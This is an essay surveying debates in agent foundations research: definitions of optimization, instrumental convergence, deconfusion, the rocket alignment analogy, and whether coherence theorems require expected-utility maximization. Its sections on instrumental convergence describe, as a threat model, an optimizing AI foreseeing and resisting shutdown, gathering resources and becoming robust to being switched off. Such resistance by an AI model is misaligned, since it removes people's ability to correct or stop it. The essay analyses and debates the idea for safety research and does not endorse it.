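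We also have to know what the agent prefers. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 2³⁰, so a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would get credit for 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that we should attribute preferences to something only if this shortens our overall description of what happens. Stating that a mind wanted these 30 results takes as long as listing them. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* discusses the same difficulty, that we can interpret anyone as optimizing very hard for whatever they are doing, and recommends considering only goals that are simple to describe. Without such a restriction, the claim about optimization is as empty as the claim that everything maximizes some utility function.

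### Optimization as convergence

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system without referring to preferences. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess of 1 and repeatedly improving it. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

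Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system. They always come to rest, but if someone moves one of them, they come to rest in different places.

Flint considers the whole system without separating the part that optimizes from the part it acts on. A growing tree therefore counts as an optimizing system, although nobody can identify which part of it does the optimizing. He also asks whether a tiny change would give a system a new target while leaving it just as robust, a property he calls retargetability. The table applies his definition to three systems, including the ball, which is his own example.

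| | Thermostat and heated room | Ball in a valley | Chess program and board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A narrow range of temperatures | The bottom of the valley | A won game |
| What it recovers from | An open window | A push, or a move to another spot in the valley | Unexpected replies by the opponent |
| What defeats it | Weather too cold for the heater | A barrier, or reshaping the ball into a cube | An error in a critical part of the code |
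| Retargetable? | Yes, by changing the setting | No | Yes: reversing one sign can make it play to lose |

Suppose an unheated room is equally likely to be at any temperature from 0 to 32 °C, and the thermostat keeps it within a preferred range one degree wide. That range covers 1/32 of the possible temperatures, so the thermostat scores 5 bits.

The ball's score depends on the baseline. If the ball is equally likely to be at any of 1,024 places in the valley, reaching the lowest scores 10 bits. But a ball left alone rolls to the bottom, and if that is the baseline, it scores zero. Yudkowsky would presumably choose zero, since he sees no reason to talk about optimization when a simpler description is available. He writes that if a coin always lands heads, we can just say so without adding that it wants to. Flint counts the ball as a weak optimizing system, at one end of a continuous scale.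 Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system stronger, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier.

Suppose a chess player making random legal moves would beat a certain opponent once in 2²⁰ games, or about once in a million. A program that beats this opponent has exerted 20 bits of optimization. A much better program that also wins exerts the same 20 bits, because no outcome is better than a win. The measure therefore depends on the problem as well as on the solver's ability.

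Chess programs also show that strong optimization is not always dangerous. A program that beats every human player threatens nobody, because it steers only the pieces on a board. The claim that strong optimization is dangerous has to be about systems that can steer many different parts of the world. Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" includes this requirement.

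### Why strong steering seems to be enough

Omohundro's chess robot, which resists shutdown and seeks resources, is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different goals to favour the same means. Omohundro derived this tendency for machines that maximize expected utility, but the reasoning seems to apply to any system that steers outcomes strongly enough.

Flint's robot illustrates this. The more kinds of disturbance it can overcome, the more strongly it optimizes. A barrier is one disturbance, and a person who keeps carrying the ball uphill is another. Switching the robot off also prevents it from returning the ball, so a robot that is good enough at foreseeing obstacles will try to avoid being switched off. Spare batteries and a second robot would help it deal with further obstacles. None of these steps depends on the target being a ball at the bottom of a valley,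 or on the robot satisfying the VNM axioms. It might violate them by overweighting small probabilities, as people do, and still work out that it can't move anything while it is off.

In the discussion of Flint's essay, a reader made the general case for AI risk. As AI systems become more general, people will give them more of the economically useful tasks. The systems will also become more robust to disturbances, which may come to include our attempts to turn them off. A system with a slightly wrong target would then reach it even if we tried to stop it. The reader mentioned expected-utility maximization only as one possible design for a general AI system, and considered this a strength of the argument.

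In his essay, Yudkowsky suggests why a slightly wrong target could do so much harm. Forcing a switch into the right position requires putting at least one bit of disorder somewhere else, for example into a photon of waste heat that nobody cares about. Optimization in general puts the things an agent cares about in order and pushes the disorder into things it doesn't care about. If an AI system's goals leave out something people need, the system has no reason to keep the disorder away from it.

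Strong steering may not be enough, though. A system can be robust to some disturbances but not others. Flint's robot might cope with every barrier but stop working when one bit of its memory changes. A tree can grow back after someone cuts it down, but it does nothing to stop them. To resist shutdown, a system has to foresee it and choose actions for their results, and neither definition of optimization requires that. The informal argument is also broader than the best-known theorems on instrumental convergence, which concern agents that act optimally.

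### DragonGod's question

In late 2022 a LessWrong user called DragonGod asked why people concerned about AI risk still focused on expected-utility maximizers. Humans pursue goals without being maximizers, DragonGod argued, and evolution, the only process known to have produced general intelligence at that time, had not produced any. Nobody knew of a training method that would. DragonGod had stopped believing that advanced AI would maximize expected utility but still planned to work on AI safety, for four main reasons:

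- instrumental convergence applies to any goal-directed system;
- power-seeking systems have advantages in selection, because they are economically useful, some people want power, and systems that promote themselves spread;
- competition among many AI systems could settle into an outcome that is bad for everyone;
- AI systems could gradually outcompete humans.

On this account, arguments about maximizers may do harm, because people who notice their flaws may dismiss the danger too. DragonGod's position is some evidence that a person can drop expected utility and stay worried, but it only partly supports strong optimization as the replacement. Instrumental convergence needs a system that steers strongly, but humans could also lose out gradually to many AI systems, none of which steers the world very far.

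The question was partly a response to a tweet by Rob Bensinger of MIRI about an AI whose sole goal is to maximize the number of granite spheres. One participant thought DragonGod had read too much into it. The participant wrote that the argument would still work if the AI had a thousand equally alien goals, or all the biases that humans have, or even if it pursued spheres for one second in every five and spent the other four trying not to be turned off. DragonGod accepted that the criticism of MIRI had been unfair. The same participant thought people relied on expected utility mainly because they had no good mathematical description of goal-directed systems that assumes less.

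The most substantial defence of the older picture came from a user called tailcalled, who asked where an AI system's abilities come from. In conventional software, they come from programmers, who work out what to do and write it down. Language models such as GPT-3 gain abilities by imitating text written by people who were pursuing goals. A system can also gain abilities through consequentialism, which means choosing actions because they will have the desired results. Tailcalled expected imitation, even with further training on human feedback, to match the best humans at every task but not go much further, because an imitator cannot extend its own abilities. Far-superhuman ability would therefore require consequentialism, and many of the classical arguments about AI risk would apply to any system that used it.

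Consequentialism, in this sense, differs from maximizing expected utility, and Tailcalled gave an example of each without the other. A program that looks up the best action for every situation in a small game, using a table calculated in advance, maximizes expected utility without considering any consequences. A group of consequentialists working together can choose actions for their results without maximizing any single utility function. Tailcalled still thought that utility maximization captures the essence of consequentialism and that such groups get most of their ability from it.

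DragonGod replied that training a system to predict enough varied human text should lead to general intelligence, with no obvious limit at the human level. Another participant pointed to models trained on protein sequences, which have no human author to imitate. Tailcalled answered that evolution produced those sequences and is itself a consequentialist optimizer, which is a very broad use of the term. Models have since surpassed the best humans at some tasks, but developers now also train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards actions for their results, so this doesn't settle the disagreement.

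If tailcalled is right, the danger comes from choosing actions for their results, which is narrower than optimization in Flint's sense and broader than expected-utility maximization. Choosing actions this way also involves the foresight that the argument for instrumental convergence assumes. When asked, tailcalled agreed that there would be less reason for concern about AI if evidence showed that systems that do this are unlikely to arise.

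### Too vague, or too widely shared?

If the hard core is what a researcher can't drop without leaving the programme, strong optimization looks like a better candidate than expected utility. Scott Garrabrant, one of the two researchers behind the "embedded agency" agenda, called expected utility a theoretical mistake in the same thread, but his defence of MIRI's mathematical work, *Optimization Amplifies*, is based on the effects of optimization.

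Fear of strong optimization does not distinguish agent foundations from the rest of AI alignment. Nearly everyone in alignment shares it, including people who test language models and never prove theorems. Someone who stopped fearing strong optimization might leave alignment altogether, not just agent foundations. Similarly, Newton's and Descartes's followers both wanted to explain the orbits of the planets, so that aim was not the hard core of Newton's programme.

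The claim may also be too vague. A reviewer of Flint's essay pointed out that worrying about "optimization risks" in general means including runaway global warming and also pandemics, since bacteria optimize for infection. These call for quite different solutions. The reviewer proposed adding learning to the definition, so that an agent is something that can steer many possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. This excludes the warming climate, but people throughout alignment worry about such agents too.

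A defender can reply that agent foundations draws an unusual conclusion from the shared fear. Garrabrant agrees that we would need scientists more than mathematicians to stop an asteroid, a plague or global warming. He imagines choosing between a 1% chance of destroying the world and destroying it only if some number greater than 2 can be written with just 0s and 1s in every base from 2 to 6. He recommends the second option, since good evidence that no such number exists can make it safer even without a proof. He thinks relying on good evidence without a proof fails for AI because optimization amplifies things.

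If one of a million plans has a hidden flaw that makes it look better than all the others, someone who picks a plan at random will almost certainly avoid it, but a system that examines all million and takes the best-looking one will choose it every time. Tests on typical plans would not reveal the flaw, which is a reason to want proofs. The result would come as a surprise, as it did when Bird and Layzell's evolutionary algorithm built a radio.

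It also raises a research problem about the strength of optimization. In a method called quantilization, the system chooses at random from some top fraction of its options. If it chooses from the best-looking 1% of the million plans, it picks the flawed one only once in 10,000 times. This optimization is weaker, with a guarantee of about 7 bits, compared with 20 for taking the top plan.

Some people accept the danger but not Garrabrant's conclusion. One reader found his argument convincing for a superintelligence vastly smarter than humans, but noted that people often optimize against one another and still keep each other in check without deeply understanding how humans work. Perhaps we could preserve that balance step by step as AI systems become more capable. A researcher who hopes so can fear strong optimization as much as Garrabrant does without thinking we need a mathematical theory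 of it before anyone builds such systems.

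## The view that the core is the need for deconfusion

Researchers who hope to keep AI systems in check step by step share the fear behind agent foundations but reject its method, so the method may be what unites the programme. On this view, its members agree that nobody understands agency well enough to align a powerful agent, and that this understanding has to come before anyone builds one. Expected utility is then a tool for reaching that understanding, and researchers can replace it with a better one.

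### Thinking about a subject without talking nonsense

MIRI calls this kind of work "deconfusion". Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, defined it as making it possible to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

Soares's example was infinity. Eight plus infinity is still infinity, so subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that eight is zero. The best mathematicians of 1700 were as confused about this as a ten-year-old is today. In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor defined two sets as equal in size when their members can be paired one to one. On that definition, adding eight members to an infinite list leaves its size unchanged, and subtracting one infinite size from another has no definite answer. Soares learned this as a student, though he wasn't as good a mathematician as Cantor, because people can pass deconfusion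 on once somebody has achieved it.

Soares thought the words "optimization" and "aiming" were still in a similar state. A chess program is harmless partly because it reasons about a chessboard and not about the world, but reasoning about the world is hard to define. Ancient hunter-gatherers did it well without knowing that physical equations describe the universe. He could not explain why their confused thoughts about a forest full of spirits count as a small picture of reality when a chessboard does not, and he suspected that the question was confused too.

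Developers can build powerful AI without answering such questions. Evolution produced human minds without any model of what it was doing, and humans now use birth control even though evolution selected them for reproductive success. Soares feared that AI would surprise its developers in a similar way. He argued that people have to aim stronger optimization more precisely, and that today's concepts do not allow enough precision.

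This explains why MIRI was pleased with results that no engineer could use. Soares wrote that logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, was of no use to machine learning researchers and wasn't meant to be. It excited him because nobody could have written down such a theory a few years earlier. Outsiders can hardly check this sort of progress, and Soares conceded that they had to judge it mostly from abstract arguments. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said that without the concept of deconfusion, MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

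### The rocket alignment problem

The best-known defence of the view is Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue that MIRI published in 2018. It takes place in a world that has aeroplanes but neither calculus nor Newtonian mechanics. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon won't go there. Alfonso, a sceptic, thinks the pilot can keep the Moon in the window and steer.

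Beth's institute is studying how to fire a cannonball so that it forever circles a perfectly spherical Earth with no atmosphere. She calls this the "tiling positions" problem, a joke about MIRI's tiling agents. Alfonso objects that nobody will fire a real spacecraft out of a cannon. Beth agrees but says he is drawing "much too straight a line" from the mathematics to a design. She chose cannons because people already have good mathematics for them. Anyone who could land a rocket on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it alarms her that nobody can solve it.

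Alfonso also suspects Beth of wanting mathematical certainty about a messy world. Beth answers that she thinks the chance of success is currently about zero, so she isn't trying to raise it from 99% to 100%. She thinks vague proposals hide this, because whenever someone finds a flaw, the proposer can say that their rocket won't do that. A theorem about a rocket in a vacuum wouldn't guarantee a landing, but with the theorem in hand, steering jets might correct the remaining errors.

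Newton's theory shows why her plan would work. A cannonball in a circular orbit just above the ground has to accelerate towards the Earth's centre at v²/R, where v is its speed and R the Earth's radius. Gravity supplies an acceleration of g, so

v = √(gR) = √(9.8 m/s² × 6,370,000 m) ≈ 7.9 km/s.

Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so an object at distance r from the Earth's centre needs a speed of √(gR²/r) to stay in a circular orbit. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, which gives 7.9/√60, or about 1 km/s, and this matches the Moon's actual speed. The solution for an imaginary cannonball also works for the real Moon because the same short law governs both.

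The analogy depends on the same simple laws governing both cannonballs and rockets, which readers take for granted because they know Newton's laws. If every object in the sky moved by its own complicated rule, Beth could solve the cannonball problem completely and still know nothing about reaching the Moon. The equivalent premise for AI is that one compact theory of agency covers both the idealized agents people can analyse and the systems they will eventually build. The dialogue illustrates what would follow from this premise but gives no evidence for it. Beth partly admits this when she adds "Or maybe not!" after saying that solving the problem might teach her something fundamental.

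*An extended rocket alignment analogy* points out that Newtonian mechanics was useful for reaching the Moon but far from sufficient, and that people began to develop much of the mathematics of spaceflight only in the 1930s. One critic of the dialogue thought theory could wait even longer, until spaceplanes were in orbit and kept missing the Moon, because a few mathematicians could then work out a rough theory in time for the next launch. A defender replied that basic research doesn't follow such a schedule. The analogy is also limited because engineers who miss the Moon can try again, whereas people who fear strong optimization expect that a powerful agent with the wrong target might not allow a second attempt.

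### A criterion instead of a blueprint

In *My take on agent foundations* (2018), Alex Zhu wrote that he thought the point of the research was to state exactly what good reasoning is. He denied that it was a plan to build an AI system out of its theories, with one module for decision theory and another for logical induction, as critics often assume. He thought such a design was doomed. He was not speaking for MIRI and had not discussed his view with anyone there.

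Zhu's example was logical induction. We can think of a reasoner's probabilities as market prices for contracts that each pay a dollar if a mathematical statement turns out to be true. If the reasoner keeps pricing statements of a certain kind at 30 cents and they always prove true, a trader who notices the pattern can keep buying the contracts and make 70 cents on each. The logical induction criterion requires that no trader with a practical strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. He took this as an exact definition of never getting permanently stuck in an error.

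The algorithm that MIRI published with the criterion is far too slow to use, but Zhu valued it as proof that something can satisfy the criterion. He expected an aligned AI to satisfy the criterion too, perhaps with neural networks that look nothing like the algorithm, and he hoped people could then verify such properties formally. A participant in the discussion disagreed with that hope and wrote that the main benefit was "knowing what you're doing at all".

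Zhu treated expected utility in the same way. He compared philosophy to a science whose data are intuitions. In his account, von Neumann and Morgenstern started with some desirable features of rational behaviour as datapoints, and expected-utility maximization was a hypothesis that fitted them. A researcher who thinks this way can decide that one of the datapoints is noise or find a hypothesis that fits them better, and neither would end the search. This makes expected utility a provisional result of deconfusion, although the test that Zhu admired in logical induction is closely related to the money pump.

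### Momentum or fitness?

Richard Ngo, who had doubts about expected utility in his 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, had already challenged the hidden premise in *Realism about rationality* (Ngo, 2018). He described a mindset in which intelligence resembles momentum, which physicists define exactly as mass times velocity and which follows a few simple laws. Ngo thought intelligence might be more like evolutionary fitness. Nothing in biology makes sense without fitness, yet no biologist can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. An exact account would have to describe the organism's whole body, its genes and its surroundings.

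Ngo wrote that people who think of intelligence as being like momentum find it natural to expect a simple and powerful theory of intelligence in general. He did not count AIXI as such a theory because it works by brute force. If intelligence is instead like fitness, a theory of ideal agents may be correct but explain little about any particular mind.

Agent foundations researchers gave mixed replies. Abram Demski placed his own view, and MIRI's, closer to the fitness side, but said the difference mattered little because people need to understand rationality either way. Vanessa Kosoy was more willing to defend the momentum side, at least for some aspects of rationality. She also pointed out that biologists can define fitness well enough by counting descendants, and that a mathematical theory of which evolutionary processes are possible helps them even if applying it to real organisms takes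 much more work. Ngo granted that computational learning theory, the mathematics of what machines can learn from data, was some evidence against his view. The disputants never quite agreed on what they were arguing about, which is why Issawiki's page on the debate is titled *Something like realism about rationality*. Ngo himself later preferred a follow-up comment to his original essay.

Demski's reply weakens the hidden premise. Soares had a similar reservation, and noted that most people at MIRI did not expect solutions to alignment to compress nearly as well as calculus or Maxwell's equations. The weaker premise is easier to believe, but it may not be enough for Soares's argument. The idea of natural selection cleared up an enormous amount of confusion without letting anyone calculate in advance what a species would become. If a theory of agency were similar, people could talk sensibly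 about "aiming" a powerful optimizer but still lack the precision Soares wanted for actually aiming one.

### Dewey's reservations

In 2017 Daniel Dewey published his assessment of this research. He led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, which had funded MIRI. He and his colleagues had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write out a detailed case for the research, but they fell back on a simple one. They argued that advanced AI will be hard to correct, that small design mistakes could be catastrophic, and that people who don't know what they are doing will make many mistakes. This case depends on the general value of understanding, rather than on a particular failure that a particular theorem would prevent. Dewey acknowledged that basic science has an excellent record of finding important things that nobody could have predicted.

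He agreed with MIRI that existing formal theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory. But he knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone explain, predict or repair the behaviour of a real AI system. He expected an approach that suited advanced systems to produce some early results that were useful on current ones, at least if the two kinds of system were similar.

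Dewey was also troubled that so few AI researchers were enthusiastic about this research. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five of MIRI's papers, and had tentatively concluded that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work. He thought a better option was to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to teach them to consult people when unsure. That would not require anyone to formalize good reasoning first.

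He roughly estimated a 20% chance that a mature theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if there were little other alignment research, and a 10% chance once he accounted for the other research. That 10% was enough for him to want some of the work to continue, because so few others would fund it.

Soares replied that he had in mind theories like those of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. Machine learning researchers often use Bayesian arguments to justify a method even when no program carries out the full calculation. He added that any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will be unsure of some facts and of some logical consequences of the facts it knows. He expected a theory of that uncertainty to help with many failures at once, which is why MIRI did not match each theorem to a failure. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about missing applications,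 but it does not answer Dewey's comparison with other approaches, because Bayes's theorem can be useful without being a prerequisite.

### Ngo changes sides

By 2026 Ngo was working on agent foundations. He had been fairly dismissive of the field for his first five years in AI safety, during which he was an engineer, a doctoral student in philosophy, a forecaster and a governance researcher. He explained the change in a series of posts, *What just happened: a retrospective of AI alignment* (2026).

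Ngo thinks science advances when people invent linked concepts that replace an older way of dividing up the world, a view he credits to Kuhn and Feyerabend, among others. He argues that most alignment researchers have given up on this and improve existing systems instead. He says agent foundations is the only subfield that consistently aims at such breakthroughs, so it is the only one he considers reliably good to promote. In his view, work without that aim affects the world mostly through side effects that are hard to predict, and much of it has helped speed up AI. He isn't confident that this was bad for the world, and cares more about whether the people steering AI have integrity. He includes himself among those who went wrong.

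Ngo's claim about agent foundations concerns the field's aims, so it could be true even if the field never finds anything. It also depends on what he counts as agent foundations. When a reader offered some promising research as a counterexample, including work on defining agents in terms of cause and effect, Ngo replied that he already considered at least two of the items agent foundations.

Another reader raised almost exactly the objection that Ngo had made in 2018. The reader argued that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, so any such theory will need absurd simplifications, and that studying human intelligence more closely looks more relevant. Ngo replied that physics would have seemed too complicated for a law as simple as F = ma before Newton, and that people could have said the same of life before Darwin. He also cited expected-utility maximization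 and Turing's account of computation. He argued that people can rarely tell a messy subject from one they don't yet understand, and that in many fields it has been a terrible bet to assume the subject is messy.

Ngo conceded that this is not true of all fields. A list of successes can't establish how often the search fails, because people remember Newton and forget those who looked for equally simple laws and found nothing. In 2018 Ngo used fitness as an example of something that resists a simple theory, but his 2026 list includes Darwin's theory of evolution as a simple theory that nobody had expected. Both descriptions are accurate, but he seems to have lowered his standard from an equation that applies to each case to an idea that reorganizes a subject, which is close to what Demski had told him was enough.

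Someone else in the discussion thought that engineering often has to come first. Their example was the steam engine, which was in commercial use more than a century before thermodynamics and gave scientists something to measure. Another participant corrected this history, noting that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's research into heat. Theory and engineering therefore advanced together in this case, which counts against the view that either must wait for the other.

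The most telling comment came from an early contributor, whom a well-known paper on cooperation between programs cites for its main result. This person saw little connection between agent foundations and aligning the AI systems companies are now developing, and described the field as "only" an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy. Elsewhere in the thread, Ngo had suggested that a solution could change people's thinking as much as expected utility theory did. He granted that most people doubt this, but said that leading researchers in the field would agree and are the best placed to see a path to such a theory. But those researchers are also the people who stayed because they believed in the field, while this early contributor didn't believe in it despite enjoying the work as much as anyone.

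Ngo's hopes have shifted somewhat from the rocket dialogue. In the second post of the series, *What just happened?*, he accepts that developers have come much closer to human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He wants to use agent foundations to align neural networks that other people will build anyway. On this view, the theory no longer has to come before the engineering, but it still has to arrive in time to be useful.

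### Hard core or positive heuristic?

Lakatos distinguished a programme's hard core, the claims about the world that its members refuse to give up, from its positive heuristic, their plan for what to work on. Unlike those claims, the plan is advice, which can be fruitful or barren but not true or false. Newton's core included his laws, and his heuristic included the plan to build increasingly realistic models of the solar system.

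"Become less confused about agency" is advice, and agent foundations researchers have used it as a heuristic in Lakatos's sense. Soares put it in practical terms in 2015, when he said that MIRI looked for what it still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler. For example, if a machine meant to make diamond had unlimited computing power, nobody would know how to find the atoms in its model of the world, so computation isn't the only difficulty. Beth follows the same rule when she assumes there is no atmosphere and still can't keep her cannonball up.

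Newton, however, could solve his simplest model, and he knew which complications to add next because he could tell from his laws what the model left out. Soares's question leads researchers towards ever simpler cases until they reach one they don't know how to solve, and it may not give them any way to solve it.

The advice assumes that nobody will be able to align a powerful agent without a theory of agency, and this claim might be a hard core. It distinguishes agent foundations from the rest of alignment better than the danger of strong optimization does. Paul Christiano, who had written several papers in the field, argued in a 2016 essay that people might build "prosaic" AI, meaning powerful AI that reveals nothing new about the nature of intelligence. In *Prosaic AI alignment*, a retrospective on the essay, Morgan S (2026) calls it a foundational text for the empirical side of AI safety.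 Christiano agreed that nobody would know how to align such a system, but he denied that people had to understand more about powerful AI before they could do useful work, and he went on to do that work at OpenAI. He shared the fear of strong optimization, but dropping the claim about theory took him out of agent foundations.

MIRI's researchers also protected the claim when their plans changed. In 2017 they began a second line of research that involved building software to test their intuitions. Soares described this as the same sort of problem approached from new angles, and warned that anyone unexcited by the old work probably wouldn't like the new. He added that even if current systems became much more robust, an AI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align. When MIRI later scaled back its research, it said progress had been too slow, which is consistent with still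 needing a theory.

The early contributor is an exception, who kept the mathematics but dropped most of its connection with alignment. A more serious difficulty is that the claim doesn't specify what an agent is or which facts about agents are puzzling, and people can be confused about anything. Researchers found the gaps in their understanding by trying to complete the expected-utility recipe, much as astronomers found theirs by calculating orbits. Kepler, Descartes and Newton were all convinced that the heavens follow mathematical laws, but none of them could have computed a planet's path from that conviction alone. The hard core of Newton's programme was the particular laws he found. Beth's institute has the conviction and a list of good problems, but it hasn't found the laws yet.

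## Must an agent that avoids sure losses maximize expected utility?

The theorems that Yudkowsky compared to spotlights are the closest thing agent foundations has to laws of its own. The coherence argument uses them to support the premise that an agent that violates any VNM axiom will follow a dominated strategy in some situation. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems cited for this premise and found that none of them states or implies it. He denied that anyone had proved that such a situation always exists, even one the agent might never face.

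### What the theorems assume

| Theorem | Assumptions | Conclusion | Does it involve sure losses or dominated strategies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries with known probabilities satisfy the four axioms | The agent acts as if maximizing expected utility | No |
| Savage | Preferences over uncertain options satisfy a longer list of axioms | The same, with probabilities that come from the preferences | No |
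| Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences over propositions satisfy another list of axioms | The agent acts as if maximizing a form of expected utility | No |
| Dutch book theorems | The agent bets in line with its degrees of belief | Some set of bets guarantees a loss if and only if those beliefs break the rules of probability | Yes, but they constrain only beliefs |
| Cox | Degrees of belief satisfy certain consistency conditions | The beliefs behave like probabilities | No |
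| Complete class | Preferences are complete and transitive | No other policy dominates the agent's if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | Yes |

The first three are representation theorems, and none of them involves a loss for an agent that breaks the axioms. Cox's theorem isn't about preferences.

The Dutch book theorems involve sure losses, but they are only part of the Dutch book argument. *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018) lists three premises, only one of which is mathematical. The others are Ramsey's Thesis, about which bets a person's beliefs commit them to, and the claim that beliefs are irrational if they require someone to choose a dominated option. The essay also assumes that the person is risk-neutral and that their utility rises in proportion to some quantity. Because the argument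 assumes a utility function, it can't show that everyone must have one.

Bruno de Finetti's version comes closer. *Decision Theory for IPs* (2007), a tutorial on imprecise probabilities, describes an agent that names a price for each gamble and is willing to buy or sell any amount of it at that price. The prices are incoherent if someone can combine finitely many of these trades so that the agent loses at least some fixed positive amount whatever happens. De Finetti proved that prices are coherent if and only if they are the gambles' expected values under some probability distribution.

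This would be a coherence theorem for bets if it didn't require the agent to name a single price. Suppose one bet returns £1 if a coin lands heads, and another returns £1 if it lands tails. An agent will buy either bet for up to 40p, sell either for 60p or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between. Anyone who sells the agent both bets collects at most 80p and owes £1, while anyone who buys both pays at least £1.20 and gets £1 back. So nobody can make the agent lose for certain by trading these bets, yet no single probability of heads explains its behaviour.

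The complete class theorem is the strongest candidate. Suppose a farmer can plant one of three crops. Rice has utility 10 in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, millet has 0 and 10, and barley has 4 in both. Tossing a coin to choose between rice and millet gives an expected utility of 5 in either kind of year, so this mixture dominates barley, though neither crop does so alone. Barley also never maximizes expected utility, because whatever the chance of a wet year, either rice or millet has an expected utility of at least 5. If barley's utility were 6, nothing would dominate it, and it would be the best choice for any farmer who puts the chance of a wet year between 40% and 60%. The theorem proves in general that an option is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some assignment of probabilities.

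But the theorem assumes that the farmer already has utilities, and only adds the probabilities. Thornley explained where the proof breaks down without completeness. The proof represents each policy as a list of utilities, one for each possible state of the world. It then uses a plane to separate the available policies from those that would dominate the agent's, and the plane's slope gives the probabilities. If an agent can't compare some outcomes, its policies can't be represented as lists of utilities.

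Thornley found the same omission in Omohundro's derivation. Omohundro ignored completeness, so he treated the absence of circular preferences as if it were transitivity. But an agent might prefer A to B and B to C while being unable to compare A with C, in which case its preferences are neither circular nor transitive. Omohundro also left out continuity. He described his argument about known odds as a simpler variant of Green's 1987 argument, which assumed every VNM axiom except independence.

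### The egg and the album

Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them, and that slightly improving one option shows whether it is indifferent. Without this distinction, completeness can seem too obvious to need an argument, because an agent with two options has to do something, and we would normally call it indifferent if it sometimes picks one and sometimes the other.

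Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer one of them if we add a dollar to it. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album might have no preference, and still have none after we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, yet the person prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

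The agent that won't trade at prices between 40p and 60p also has a gap. At 50p it neither buys nor sells, and changing the price by a penny doesn't alter that.

Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against agents like these in 1997. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, and has a gap between B and each of them. It faces two choices:

1. take A, or pass it up and go on to the second choice;
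2. take B, or take A−.

The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may pass up A in the hope of getting B. At the second choice it doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may take A−. It then has only the egg when it could have had the egg and a dollar, even though it knew about both choices in advance.

Thornley grants that the agent might turn down A and later end up with A−, which it considers worse, but nothing in its preferences forces it to. He proposes that the agent never choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has turned down A can't take A−, so it takes B, which it doesn't consider worse than A.

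One reader of the essay pointed out that an agent can escape any money pump with a policy like this, even if its preferences are circular. The agent with circular tastes in fruit could refuse the last trade, but it would be refusing a fruit it prefers to the one it has. Thornley's agent never has to refuse an option it prefers, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

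In his proof, an agent passes up A and goes on to a choice between B and C. It foresaw this choice, so at least one of B and C must be no worse than A, or it would have taken A. If B is worse than A, the policy requires the agent to take C. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then it would prefer A to B and B to C, and so A to C. Both options would be worse than A, which contradicts the fact that at least one is not.

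The policy needed one change. Suppose an agent turns down £10 for a lottery ticket, the ticket loses, and somebody offers it £9. Both £9 and nothing are worse than the £10 it turned down, so the policy forbids both, though the agent should clearly take the £9. After a reader raised a case like this, Thornley restricted the policy to situations in which the agent has learned nothing new since turning down the earlier option. Another reader noted that the agent also has to remember what it turned down, which takes resources.

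### Gustafsson's reply to policies of this kind

Gustafsson's book presents a money pump meant to work even on a careful agent. It depends on the principle that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what can still happen, which he calls Decision-Tree Separability. At the second choice, A is no longer available and the agent doesn't prefer B to A−, so taking A− can't be irrational. Yet passing up A and then taking A− is irrational as a whole. Gustafsson holds that an irrational sequence must contain at least one irrational choice, so the mistake must have been to pass up A. He concludes that an agent should always take A rather than go on to a choice between A− and B. He uses this rule to construct a series of trades in which an agent with a preferential gap has no acceptable way to avoid a loss.

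Thornley answers that this might show that gaps are irrational, but a forecast about AI needs the premise that advanced AI systems will in fact ignore options that are no longer open. A system that follows Thornley's policy considers those options, and has good reason to.

The rule is also odd in itself, as a reader of Thornley's essay pointed out. If someone can't rank an apple against a banana, the rule would have them take the banana now rather than keep a choice between the apple and a slightly bruised banana, even though they could keep the choice and then take the apple. A tiny risk of ending up with the bruised banana would be a reason to take the unbruised banana now if they valued the two fruits exactly equally, but being unable to rank them is different from valuing them equally.

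Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If he can't show that rationality requires complete preferences, these arguments don't apply to agents whose preferences are incomplete.

### The defenders' replies

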